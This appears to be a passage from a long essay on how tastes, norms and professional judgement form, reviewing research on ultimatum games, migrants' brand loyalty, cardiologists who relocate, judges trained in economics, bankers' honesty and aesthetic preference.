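Buying and selling may also affect how people think they should treat each other. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) compared fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, mainly using the ultimatum game. In this game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. If the second person refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so the first person would offer as little as possible.

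No society behaved that way, but the societies differed much more than groups of university students usually do. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some Au and Gnau people in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts a person under an obligation to the giver, much as the Ik feared when they mended their roofs at night. In another game, players contributed to a common fund, and the Orma of Kenya compared it to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for local projects such as schools. The players seem to have applied norms from everyday life to games they had never seen before.

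Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where they gained more from working together. Individuals' own wealth and involvement in markets did not explain what they offered. This suggests that people followed a local standard, which even those who rarely traded had learned. Henrich and colleagues reported a second round of studies in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They measured market involvement by how much of their food people bought, and again found more equal offers where involvement was higher. But fifteen societies is a small sample, and they differ in many ways. Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, but it may also grow more easily where people already do so.

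Experiments can assign people to a market at random, and a well-known one suggested the opposite. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people in Germany a choice between receiving ten euros and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46% took the money and let the mouse die. When a buyer and a seller could bargain over the mouse's life, 72% of sellers accepted ten euros or less.

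*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) points out that the traders had decided repeatedly, while the people deciding alone had decided only once. Moral behaviour also declined when people decided repeatedly without a market, so repetition could account for the difference. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 experiments that different research teams had designed to answer the same question. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, but the results depended heavily on how the experiment was designed.

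These findings do not contradict the fieldwork, because an hour in a laboratory market is very different from a childhood in a trading town. A change in behaviour inside a market also does not meet Bowles's test for a change in values, which requires an effect in some unrelated situation. None of these studies followed people who moved from one economy to another, but research on brands has done something similar.

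### Brands after a move

In the United States, a leading brand's share of sales varies by an average of 41 percentage points across regional markets, according to *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016). A brand with half the sales in one city might have 9% in another. These differences can be very old. In six product categories, including ground coffee, the order in which the surviving brands entered a city predicts their order of market share there today, even though some arrived more than a century ago.

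Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied how people's brand purchases change when they move between states. They used two years of scanned purchases from 38,098 households in 238 product categories, and a survey of where each household's main shopper was born and when she had moved. In each category they counted only purchases of the two leading brands and calculated the top brand's share. They then measured how much of the gap in that share between the old state and the new one each migrant had closed.

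Recent migrants had already closed about 60% of the gap between purchases in their old state and their new one. Suppose a woman moves from a state where the top brand of coffee has 80% of purchases to one where it has 50%. The brand's share of her own purchases falls almost at once by 60% of that 30-point gap, to 62%. The remaining 12 points take about 25 years to halve, at which point she buys the brand 56% of the time. Fifty years after moving, migrants still differed detectably from their neighbours.

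Several checks support the idea that the old state caused this difference. The researchers could follow only 226 households that moved during or shortly before the two years of records. Those who had not yet moved bought much like their neighbours in the old state, so they had apparently not chosen a new state because its brands suited them. When a brand came onto the market only after someone had moved, their birthplace did not predict whether they bought it. People who moved as small children ended up buying much like their new neighbours, and people who moved after 25 also adapted, so childhood does not permanently fix brand preferences.

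Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the immediate change to supply, because a move changes the prices, advertisements and available products around a person but not her past. But a move also changes her neighbours, so some of the immediate change may be compliance.

If much of the immediate change were compliance, the change should be largest for products that other people see, such as beer, soft drinks and ketchup. It was smaller for these products than for others, which favours the supply explanation. The test is not decisive, because watching friends drink a brand for years may also strengthen the preference a migrant brings with her, and this could hide a good deal of compliance. The supply explanation also rests partly on factors for which the researchers had no data, such as shelf space. Prices, in-store displays and shop advertising together explained 49% of the variation between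 markets in a simple comparison, but only 21% when the researchers estimated these effects from changes over time.

### Taste, information and supply

The movers study is the best available starting point for estimating how much of these differences comes from supply and how much from what people carry with them. If supply caused all of the immediate change after a move, it would account for about 60% of the variation in brand shares between states, and less if some of the change was compliance. The other 40% or so comes from people's past. As with the twin studies, neither figure includes tastes that the whole country shares.

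The 40% includes more than internalised taste. Bronnenberg and colleagues describe it as a stock of "brand capital" that loses about 2.6% of its value each year, but acknowledge that it could consist of habit, beliefs about quality, remembered advertising or years of seeing what friends bought. It mattered more for heavily advertised and socially visible products. It also persisted for products that have little advertising and that guests rarely see, which suggests that habit is part of the explanation.

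Beliefs matter a great deal when two products are demonstrably equally good. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the average American shopper chose a national brand of headache remedy over the store's own version 26% of the time. Pharmacists, who know that the active ingredients are the same, did so 9% of the time. Most of the demand for those brands seems to come from a lack of information. Shoppers have no equivalent fact to learn about yogurt or biscuits, though the Mariano's tastings suggest that beliefs matter there too.

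Information about a product sometimes cannot be separated from the experience of using it. Bronnenberg and Dubé describe a clinical trial in which a branded antihistamine worked better for people who had seen that brand's advertisement than for people who had seen a competitor's. If a brand's reputation can alter a physical reaction, it may also alter how a drink tastes. A blind tasting would then remove part of what the buyer enjoys, as well as a possible source of error.

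Little evidence exists on how long a person's brand preferences last. In 1941 a researcher named Guest asked 813 schoolchildren for their favourite brands in 16 categories. Twelve years later, he reached a fifth of them, and their answers matched in 39% of cases. By 1961 the figure was 26%. Some answers would have matched by chance, particularly where one brand was popular with everybody. Childhood favourites therefore seem to influence many adults' preferences without determining what they buy.

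Taste also affects supply. Shops commonly give a brand shelf space in proportion to its sales, so past purchases influence what customers see today. Bronnenberg and colleagues simulated such a market, giving the leading brand 75% of sales at the start and adding random shocks every year. When buyers' habits were as persistent as those of the real households, the brand's share was still within ten percentage points of 75% after a century in 72% of the simulations. When habits faded quickly, this happened in only 22%. A newcomer who buys the local coffee because the shop stocks little else may therefore be following the tastes of people who shopped there long before she arrived.

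## Professions: medicine, law and finance

Professionals write down much of what they know in textbooks, guidelines and codes of conduct. But newcomers still have to learn, mostly from colleagues, which cases a rule covers and what counts as doing the job well. What colleagues teach varies by region and firm, so two well-trained doctors may treat the same patient differently, each believing that any competent colleague would agree.

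### Learning to see what colleagues see

In *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) studied a recording of two archaeologists mapping the layers of soil in the side of a pit. The professor, Ann, was drawing the map while her student, Sue, measured points for her to plot. Ann asked for the ground surface as far as the 90 mark. Sue moved her tape to 90, but Ann corrected her before she had read out a number. Ann wanted measurements along the whole stretch, "wherever there's a change in slope". When Sue went too far along again, Ann pointed to a place "where it stops being flat", and then to several more.

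Sue knew what a change in slope was, but she had to learn which of the many small irregularities in a bank of earth an archaeologist would count as one. A longer definition would not have taught her this, because she would have had to learn how to apply the added words too.

Written standards have the same problem. Students at this field school recorded soil colour by wetting a sample and comparing it with a Munsell chart, a set of standard colour patches that archaeologists use worldwide. Unlike soil, the patches are glossy, and many soils fall between two patches in colour, so students looking at the same sample sometimes disagreed. The form had no space for recording doubt, so later readers would have thought the judgements more certain than they were.

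The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some of what makes an activity worthwhile is available only to those who do it. *Missing the point?* (2026), an essay on his book *After Virtue*, explains that people can achieve a practice's internal goods, such as a chess player's tactical awareness, only by taking part in it according to its standards. Money, status and power are external goods because they are only accidentally connected with any particular practice. If MacIntyre is right, outsiders will also struggle to recognise internal goods, as when someone who has never played chess sees who won but can't tell whether the winner played well.

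This gives practitioners a reason to want to judge their own work. But any group whose members agree could give the same reason, even if they are all wrong.

Goodwin's other example is the trial of four Los Angeles police officers for beating Rodney King, a Black motorist they had stopped for speeding. A bystander had filmed the beating in 1991. The prosecutors thought the video needed no explanation, but the defence called police experts to teach the jury how an officer would see it. One expert divided the beating into ten uses of force, each followed by a pause to assess the suspect. Another, Sergeant Charles Duke, discussed a moment when King lay face down while an officer reached for handcuffs. Duke classed a bend in King's leg and a slight rise of his buttocks as the beginning of aggression. The jury acquitted all four officers. A year later, a federal jury convicted two of them of violating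 King's civil rights.

Goodwin treats the archaeologists and the police as examples of the same thing, and both groups did teach people to pick out and categorize small details. But archaeologists who think they have found the trace of an ancient post can dig further and may find they were wrong. Nobody could check in this way whether King was starting to be aggressive, because the experts also supplied the standard for what counted as aggression. They were testifying for one side in a trial, so their account is weak evidence of what officers normally see.

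### Cardiologists who move

Medicine allows a better test of how strongly professional training shapes what people do, because insurance records show what the same doctor did in different places. In 2012 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, spent $13,596 per patient in the Miami region and $7,998 in the Minneapolis region, after adjusting for age, race, sex and local prices. Patients in high-spending regions do not seem to be much healthier. Rates of a single operation can also differ greatly. In 1973 researchers found that children's tonsils were removed ten times as often in some Vermont towns as in others.

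Molitor examined cardiologists' decisions about whether to order an early catheterisation after a heart attack. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries of the heart and injects dye to find the blockage with X-rays. Surgeons need this information before they can operate. The more conservative approach is to give drugs that dissolve clots, and to catheterise only if the symptoms persist. Between 1998 and 2012, an average of 43% of patients had a catheterisation within two days of reaching hospital, but the figure ranged from 24% to 73% across regions.

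Heart attacks suit this kind of study because patients cannot travel far to find a doctor who shares their views. Molitor's records covered 19,945 cardiologists, of whom 3,089 moved between regions. The movers immediately closed about two-thirds of the gap between their old region and their new one, then changed no further over the next eight years.

Suppose a cardiologist moves from a region where 35% of patients have an early catheterisation to one where 50% do. She would close two-thirds of that gap and order the procedure for 45% of her patients. The range of 60% to 80% that Molitor later published would put her between 44% and 47%. Catheterisation was becoming more common everywhere, so her actual rate would keep rising, but she would stay about five points below her new neighbours. By contrast, a household that moves gives up many of its old brands at first, then drifts slowly away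 from the rest for decades.

The sudden change is hard to explain as learning. In 1993, Charles Phelps and Cathleen Mooney proposed a well-known theory that regions have different "schools of thought" about good treatment. In their account, doctors absorb one in training and revise their views as they see what their neighbours do. If so, the cardiologist should move gradually towards 50% as the evidence accumulates. Experienced doctors should also change less than beginners, because they have more old evidence to outweigh. But cardiologists who moved more than eight years after finishing their training changed about as much as those who moved earlier.

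Local conditions are a more likely explanation, though the availability of equipment seems to matter little. A cardiologist cannot order a catheterisation at a hospital without a laboratory for it, but 89% of the patients were in hospitals that had one. When Molitor looked only at those hospitals, the result hardly changed. Cardiologists who moved to more aggressive hospitals also changed more than those who moved to less aggressive ones. Missing equipment would produce the opposite pattern, since moving to a hospital without a laboratory forces a doctor to change and moving to one with a laboratory does not.

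The rest could be compliance. If the emergency staff at a cardiologist's new hospital prepare every patient for the laboratory, she would have to stop them each time she preferred to wait. She may also worry about being sued, since courts sometimes judge a doctor by what other doctors in the area do. Either pressure could affect her decisions from her first day without changing her opinion of the treatment. But the hospital may also have technicians who are unusually good at the procedure, or a laboratory staffed at night, and then ordering it more often may be the right decision there. The change would be sudden under any of these explanations, so we can't use its timing to distinguish them.

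The cardiologists' old regions still had some influence on how they practised after they moved. Errors in measuring a doctor's surroundings could make movers seem less adaptable than they are, so Molitor also compared doctors in the same hospital who had come from different places. On the most cautious estimate, a doctor from a region with a 50% rate of early catheterisation would still order it about 2.5 percentage points more often than a colleague from a region with a 35% rate. That difference could come from skill, habit or conviction.

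### What doctors take with them

Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that doctors matter more than the places they work in. They used Medicare records from 1998 to 2013 and included every specialty. Their model has two stages. In the first, a patient's own wishes and health, together with local conditions, determine how many different doctors the patient sees in a year. In the second, the amount of care the patient receives from each doctor depends on the patient, the doctor and the place:

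log of care received = patient + doctor + place.

Badinski and colleagues could estimate each term because patients and doctors meet in different combinations. If the same patient receives more care from one doctor than from another in the same town, the difference must come from the doctors. If a doctor provides more care after moving, to patients who are otherwise similar, the increase comes from the place. They then calculated how much smaller the gap between high-spending and low-spending regions would be if every region had the same kind of doctors, and repeated the calculation for patients and places.

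| Share of the gap due to | All care | Primary care | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 35% | 19% | 3% |
| Patients | 46% | 51% | 13% |
| Practice environment | 13% | 26% | 82% |
| Which patients see which doctors | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because cardiology is evidently unusual. A family doctor deciding whether to order a blood test depends much less on a laboratory and a trained team than a cardiologist does. Badinski and colleagues found that doctors in general closed only about 40% of the gap when they moved. Younger doctors also adapted faster than older ones, which Molitor did not find among cardiologists.

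The 35% figure is also too broad a measure of professional taste. Only 20 of the 35 points come from doctors in the same specialty treating similar patients differently. The other 15 arise because some regions have more specialists, who provide more care than family doctors wherever they work.

Even for cardiology alone, Molitor's results imply that doctors explain about a third of the differences between regions, while Badinski's imply 3%. The two studies measured different things. Molitor followed a single decision about patients who were already in hospital. Badinski and colleagues counted all the care that cardiologists provided in a year, and most of the regional difference came from how many cardiologists a patient saw.

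Doctors often decide whether a patient needs another doctor, but the model counts differences in referral habits as part of the practice environment. If the environment's whole effect on the number of doctors seen were attributed to doctors instead, their share of the gap for all care would rise from 35% to 68%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. The 13% for practice environment is also the net result of two larger effects that partly cancel out, so it does not mean that hospitals and their customs hardly matter.

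A separate survey gives some idea of what these doctors take with them. Researchers had described imaginary patients to doctors in 96 regions and asked what they would recommend. They called doctors who favoured aggressive treatment for dying patients "cowboys". Badinski and colleagues found that doctors provided more care to real patients in regions with more cowboys among the family doctors. A doctor who answers a questionnaire does not have to worry about a nurse's disapproval or the number of free beds, so the answers probably reflect beliefs and values more than compliance. However, this is only a correlation between regions, and about half of the similar relationships they examined were too weak to distinguish from chance.

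These beliefs and values may still come from a community. American doctors tend to practise in the area where they trained, so a teaching hospital that favours aggressive care could influence a region for decades. The model would attribute that influence to the doctors, because they would keep practising the same way if they moved.

### Judges who studied economics

Researchers can rarely observe a profession acquiring a new standard, but American judges acquired one on a known date. From 1976 to 1998, Henry Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week, expenses-paid course at a beachside hotel. Business and conservative foundations provided much of the money. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, and the topics ranged from property rights to basic statistics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic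 presidents.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares judges' decisions before and after the course, using about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences. Judges who choose to study economics may already be changing their minds, which would make the course look more influential than it was. But the course was usually full and admitted people in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly accidental. The paper therefore compares judges who had just attended with others who went earlier or later. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the judges who had attended were not simply hearing different cases.

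After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, voted more often against government agencies that regulate labour and the environment, and were more likely to send offenders to prison. An earlier version of the paper by Ash and colleagues also reported more conservative decisions in economic cases generally. They later gave that result less weight, partly because the measure covered only 5% of cases.

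The result for prison sentences is the most interesting, because criminal law was not a major part of the course. It comes close to passing Bowles's test for a changed preference, since a lecture on prices is a very different setting from a sentencing hearing. Compliance is also an unlikely explanation, because federal judges have their jobs for life and the lecturers had no power over them after the course.

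The judges may nevertheless have changed their beliefs more than their values. Economists of the time argued that heavier punishments deter crime. A judge who had always wanted less crime and came to believe this would give harsher sentences without valuing anything new. But the course also presented economic efficiency as a standard for good decisions, which is a matter of value. We cannot tell from the sentences alone whether the judges had adopted the belief or the value. One test would be how they responded to evidence that longer sentences deter less than economists had thought.

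Ash and colleagues could estimate the course's effects only over the first few years, which also limits what the study can show about internalisation. The comparison group consists of judges who attended in other years, so once everyone has attended, nobody is left to compare them with. When Ash and colleagues added judges who never attended, the course no longer had a detectable effect on language, though its effects on regulation and sentencing remained. The non-attenders' use of economic language was apparently already growing faster, perhaps because they had learned it from colleagues' opinions or law reviews.

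Unlike Sue, the judges learned a standard they could put into words. Judge Paul Michel said the course had helped give him a principled basis for deciding close cases. Statutes and precedents constrain judges least in such cases, so their own sense of a good outcome probably has the most influence there.

### Bankers reminded of their work

Hoff and Stiglitz imagined a man who becomes less honest by working at a bank, and an experiment has tested something similar. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered questions about their jobs, such as their position at the bank, and the others answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss paid about $20,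 and nobody could check the reports.

Bankers who had answered the everyday questions reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. Honest reports would average 50%, so this second group reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins, assuming nobody reported a win as a loss. Cohn and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of this group had cheated. Similar questions had no significant effect on 133 people who worked in other industries or on 222 students.

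The comparison group answered honestly, although its members had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. If the industry had made them dishonest in general, they should have cheated even without a reminder of their jobs. The pattern is closer to what Kelman called identification. It also does not fit the explanation that bankers cheat because they expect other bankers to, since in a further experiment, reminding bank employees of their work did not change their predictions of how much their colleagues would cheat.

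But the original result is based on little evidence. The 61 bankers in the professional group made 610 tosses and reported about 50 more wins than chance would predict. Ten people who each claimed to have won every toss could have produced that excess.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) tried to repeat the experiment in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*. FORRT's replication catalogue, in its entry *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, lists the attempt as a failed replication because bankers who had thought about their work were not significantly more dishonest than those who had not. The team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Rahwan and colleagues suspected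 that only banks with a sound culture had been willing, and the original researchers made the same point in reply.

Both results could therefore be right, if banks differ. But the first may have been a fluke, and nobody can rule that out while the banks most likely to show the effect do not let researchers in. The experiments do not justify a general claim that banking makes people dishonest.

### Telling expertise from custom

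Cardiologists in a region with a 35% catheterisation rate and those in a region with a 50% rate may each feel that they can see which patients need the procedure. Expertise and local custom feel much the same to the person who has them. When practitioners can't explain a judgement, it may come from either, so outsiders need other evidence to tell which.

One sign of custom is that people adopt the local standard whether it is good or bad. In *Physician practice migration and changes in practice style*, Young, Zepeda and colleagues (2023) followed family doctors in Massachusetts who moved to a new workplace, and tracked their referrals for MRI scans that medical guidelines consider inappropriate. Doctors soon ordered more of these scans if their new colleagues ordered more, and fewer if their new colleagues ordered fewer. The change was smaller where the new colleagues disagreed among themselves.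 A nearby scanner would be just as convenient whether or not colleagues agreed, so this suggests that the doctors were responding to a norm.

The scan study could separate good practice from bad because research-based guidelines already existed. Guidelines help less when the right choice depends on the hospital. Suppose early catheterisation saves three extra lives per hundred patients at a hospital that performs it every day, but causes one extra death per hundred at a hospital that seldom does. Two cardiologists who follow opposite customs may then both be right, and one who changes her practice on the day she moves is using good judgement. Molitor mentions earlier research that found such regional effects for heart attacks.

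MacIntyre's distinction suggests another check. If surgeons recommend an operation less often after its fee falls, although their patients are no different, then money, an external good, was influencing what they presented as a medical judgement. Their agreement with each other would then have been poor evidence that the higher rate was correct, though the lower rate might not be correct either.

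The most direct evidence is what happens to patients. Comparing regions is unreliable because their patients differ, but doctors who move allow a better comparison. Molitor looked at days when only one cardiologist was admitting patients to a hospital and found no sign that doctors from aggressive regions received different patients from their colleagues. Researchers could compare survival rates on the days when each kind of doctor was on duty. If patients in a conservative region did better under newcomers from aggressive ones, the local doctors had been too cautious, even if they were sure of their judgment.

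## Aesthetics: music, images and taste

A hospital can check its cardiologists' judgement by counting how many patients survive, but nobody can check an art critic this way, because the only evidence that a painting is good seems to be that people like it, or that people with respected taste do. When critics agree, they may all be noticing something in the painting, or they may have learned to admire the same things.

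### Hume's judges and Bourdieu's classes

The philosopher David Hume took the first view in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty lies in people's feelings, but thought some qualities in objects naturally produce those feelings in anyone who perceives them properly. He thought most people fail to perceive them properly because their senses are dull or they lack experience. For Hume, the standard of taste was the joint verdict of judges with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide knowledge of other works and no prejudice.

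Hume illustrated delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. No such physical evidence can settle a disagreement about a painting, so Hume looked at whether admiration for a work lasted. Homer, for example, had been admired in ancient Athens and Rome and still was in the Paris and London of Hume's day. He also thought some disagreements were nobody's fault, because people differ in temperament and age, and feel more at home with the manners of their own country.

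The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu took the second view in *Distinction* (1979), which drew on surveys of more than 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. University teachers and artists were much more likely than manual workers to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* as a favourite, and much less likely to choose the *Blue Danube*. Educated people were also more willing to say that a photograph of cabbages could be beautiful, while people with little schooling wanted a beautiful subject, such as a sunset.

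Bourdieu explained these patterns by habitus, the dispositions people absorb from their upbringing. Habitus affects how they speak, eat and furnish a room as well as which music they like, and they experience it as their own nature. A child who hears Bach at home learns a way of listening that makes Bach enjoyable and the *Blue Danube* faintly embarrassing, rather than a rule that Bach is superior. Schools and employers then treat her ease with such music as a sign of ability, so a taste she owes to her family's position helps her keep that position. Stigler and Becker's joking definition of good music, as the music educated people like, is close to what Bourdieu seriously argued.

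If Hume is right, people who look at many paintings should come to agree more, whatever their background. Repeated viewing should raise their opinion of good paintings and lower their opinion of bad ones. If Bourdieu is right, practice should mainly make people more fluent in the taste of their own class. People from the same home should also like similar things, and people from societies with different music should disagree even about sounds that seem naturally pleasant. Neither account fully explains why two sisters from the same home disagree, though Hume could attribute it to temperament.

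Critics are poor evidence. Practice takes time and money, so most people who qualify as Hume's judges have probably also had the upbringing Bourdieu described. Researchers have learned more from people with little exposure to the art in question.

### Consonance in Boston and the Amazon

Western listeners find some pairs of notes pleasant together (consonant) and others harsh (dissonant). Consonant pairs have frequencies in simple ratios, such as 2:1 for an octave and 3:2 for a perfect fifth. A sung note at 200 vibrations per second also contains higher frequencies at 400, 600, 800 and so on. The note a fifth above it contains 300, 600 and 900. All of these are multiples of 100, so the two notes together resemble parts of a single, lower note.

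A note only a major second above the first, the distance between neighbouring notes such as C and D, has a frequency of about 225 Hz. The combined frequencies now fit a single note badly. The two lowest are also too close for the inner ear to separate fully, so the listener hears a rapid flutter, about 25 times a second, which researchers call roughness. Dissonant pairs can therefore sound unpleasant either because their frequencies do not fit together or because they are rough.

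McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, played such pairs to 28 people in Boston with no musical training and to 31 Tsimane', who live in small villages in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' rarely sing or play in groups, so they have little experience of hearing different notes at once. The Bostonians found consonant pairs more pleasant. The difference was large for synthetic notes (d = 1.21, where d is the difference between two averages relative to how much the scores vary) and smaller for sung notes (d = 0.65). Among the Tsimane', the values were 0.10 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from no preference.

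The Tsimane' understood the task, since they rated laughs as more pleasant than gasps and smooth tones as more pleasant than rough ones. With only 31 people, the experiment could have missed a slight preference for consonance, but it probably would not have missed one as strong as that found in Boston.

Yet when the researchers asked whether each pair of notes was one sound or two, both groups were more likely to mistake a consonant pair for a single sound, especially an octave. This effect, called fusion, probably comes from the way people tell voices apart. The frequencies in one person's voice are multiples of a common frequency, so the brain groups frequencies that fit this pattern.

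McPherson and colleagues tested online whether 100 Western listeners liked consonant pairs of notes because the notes fuse. Pairs that fused more did tend to get higher ratings, but the octave fused most without being rated the most pleasant. Listeners who fused consonant pairs most strongly also liked them no more than others did (a correlation of 0.01). The difference between consonant and dissonant pairs seems to come from hearing, but people most likely learn to prefer one kind from the music they grow up with.

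Other researchers have challenged the conclusions of a 2016 study of the Tsimane', as Popescu, Neuser and colleagues (2019) note in *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise*. Popescu and colleagues add that a preference can vary between cultures and still have a partly biological basis. In *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals*, Armitage, Lahdelma and colleagues (2023) object that the 2016 study left out highly dissonant chords. They also point out that its Tsimane' listeners did dislike the smallest intervals when they heard both notes in both ears.

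That last detail counts more against the idea that all dislike of dissonance is learned than against the idea that liking consonance is. Lahdelma, Eerola and Armitage (2022) explain in *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* that playing one note to each ear almost eliminates roughness. When the notes were played this way, the Tsimane' no longer minded the small intervals, but Western listeners still did. Apparently the Tsimane' disliked only the roughness, whereas the Westerners also disliked the combination of notes.

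Lahdelma and colleagues describe a similar result from two remote groups in north-west Pakistan, who disliked a harsh cluster of neighbouring notes but did not prefer the major chord that Western listeners find agreeable. Some of these groups' music has several parts, so hearing harmony does not seem to be enough to produce this preference. Lahdelma and colleagues think it comes from familiarity with Western scales. They point to a crude model that predicts Western listeners' ratings only from whether a combination of notes can come from a major scale. It performs as well as elaborate models of how closely the frequencies fit together.

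Lahdelma and colleagues suggest that Western music settled on those combinations because fusion made them stand out and people came to like them by hearing them often. The history of the major third supports this, because its notes fit together well acoustically but Western musicians only gradually came to regard it as consonant.

### Learning to like rough sounds

Even if people everywhere dislike roughness, a community might teach its members to enjoy it. Women in north-eastern Lithuania have traditionally sung *sutartinės*, in which the voices are often about a major second apart, and singers value the clash for its bell-like sound. Armitage and colleagues compared 24 of these singers with Lithuanian women who were not musicians and with English-speaking women, both musicians and non-musicians.

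They first measured reactions that people have little time to control. Each woman heard either a fifth or a slightly narrowed major second, then classified a word such as "lively" or "morgue" as positive or negative. People usually answer faster when the feeling of the sound matches that of the word. The singers averaged 691 milliseconds when the two matched (a fifth with a positive word, or a second with a negative one) and 706 when they clashed. The other groups were 6 to 10 milliseconds slower when sound and word clashed, and the size of the slowdown did not differ reliably between groups.

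The groups did differ when they had time to reflect. On a scale from 1 to 7, the singers rated the interval of a second at 3.54, the Western non-musicians at 3.36, the Western musicians at 2.87 and the Lithuanian non-musicians at 2.11. Armitage and colleagues conclude that culture changes people's considered opinion of a rough sound but not their automatic aversion to it.

The ratings do not fit that conclusion neatly. The singers rated the second only slightly higher than Western women with no musical training and no experience of these songs did. They also gave the fifth the highest rating of any group, 5.67, perhaps because the recording used a women's choir. The difference between their two ratings was 2.13 points, larger than the Western non-musicians' 1.83. The singers differed most clearly from other Lithuanians, who disliked the second more than any other group did.

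All four groups could also have learned the same automatic reactions, since they had presumably heard Western music all their lives. The Tsimane' are better evidence that the dislike of roughness does not depend on hearing such music, although nobody has yet measured their reaction times in this way.

Musical training can also weaken the link between roughness and displeasure. Popescu and colleagues asked 30 people in Germany to rate the roughness and pleasantness of 80 isolated chords, taken from classical, jazz and avant-garde pieces or generated at random. On average, participants rated rougher chords as less pleasant. But those with more musical experience were more likely to rate the two qualities independently, for example by calling a chord both rough and pleasant. The experiment can't show whether practice had made them better judges, as Hume would say, or whether their taste reflected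 a class background that gave them access to lessons, as Bourdieu would suspect.

### Seeing a painting again

Paintings allow a more direct test, because researchers can control how often people see them. Cutting (2003) began with the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his Impressionist friends' work when few others wanted it. Caillebotte left it to the French state, which accepted only part. The works from his collection that now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris appear in about 50 books each in Cornell University's libraries, and the others in about 10.

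Cutting took 66 pictures that Caillebotte had painted or owned and paired each with another by the same artist, of similar date and subject. Cutting and an assistant searched libraries for reproductions of all 132 pictures and found 4,232 in 980 books. When 166 students saw the pairs, they preferred the more frequently reproduced picture 59% of the time. They claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures, and those who had never studied art history showed the same preference as those who had. Children aged six to nine chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

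Cutting thinks adults like these pictures partly because they have seen them before, in books and on posters, without remembering it. But publishers may reproduce the best pictures most often, and adults may like them because they can recognize their quality. The results from children do not rule this out, because on Hume's account a seven-year-old is unlikely to be a good judge of art.

Cutting therefore changed what students saw. At the start of 21 lectures on perception, he showed a new class some of the pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less reproduced picture of each pair appeared four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, the students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in a class two years earlier. The pictures were the same, so quality alone cannot explain the drop. Differences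 between the two classes might explain some of it, because Cutting had not assigned students at random.

All of Cutting's painters were famous, however. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment that included paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing landscapes sold widely but whom one critic accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". For comparison, the experiment also used paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part. Some saw the paintings during classes, up to five times each, and a control group did not.

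Students who had seen Kinkade's paintings before liked them less than the control group did. This did not happen with Millais. The university's announcement quotes one researcher as saying that students came to like Millais more, though the researchers' own summary does not claim this. Either way, the result fits Hume better than it fits the idea that people like whatever they are used to. Meskin and colleagues propose a rough test of bad art, which is whether people like it less the more they see it.

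In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replied that one bad artist cannot represent all bad art, and that a fair test would need at least two good and two bad painters from the same period. Kinkade's pictures differ from Millais's in more than quality. Kinkade's may become boring sooner, or British students may have learned to regard such pictures as vulgar and noticed more reasons to do so each time they saw them. Bourdieu would favour the second explanation.

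The proposed test is also circular. While planning further experiments, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's crude-looking paintings as examples of bad art. They came to like the paintings more as they saw more of them, so they left Eloyan out, reasoning that exposure should have made them like bad paintings less. But if researchers drop every supposedly bad artist whose work people come to like more with exposure, they cannot find out whether exposure ever improves people's opinion of bad art.

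Cutting said he had ignored quality because he had no idea how to measure it, and he did not claim that it is irrelevant. He described familiarity as one of six influences on which paintings become famous, along with others such as early purchases by collectors and publicity from museums. Familiarity probably helps keep a painting famous, but it does not explain how the painting became famous.

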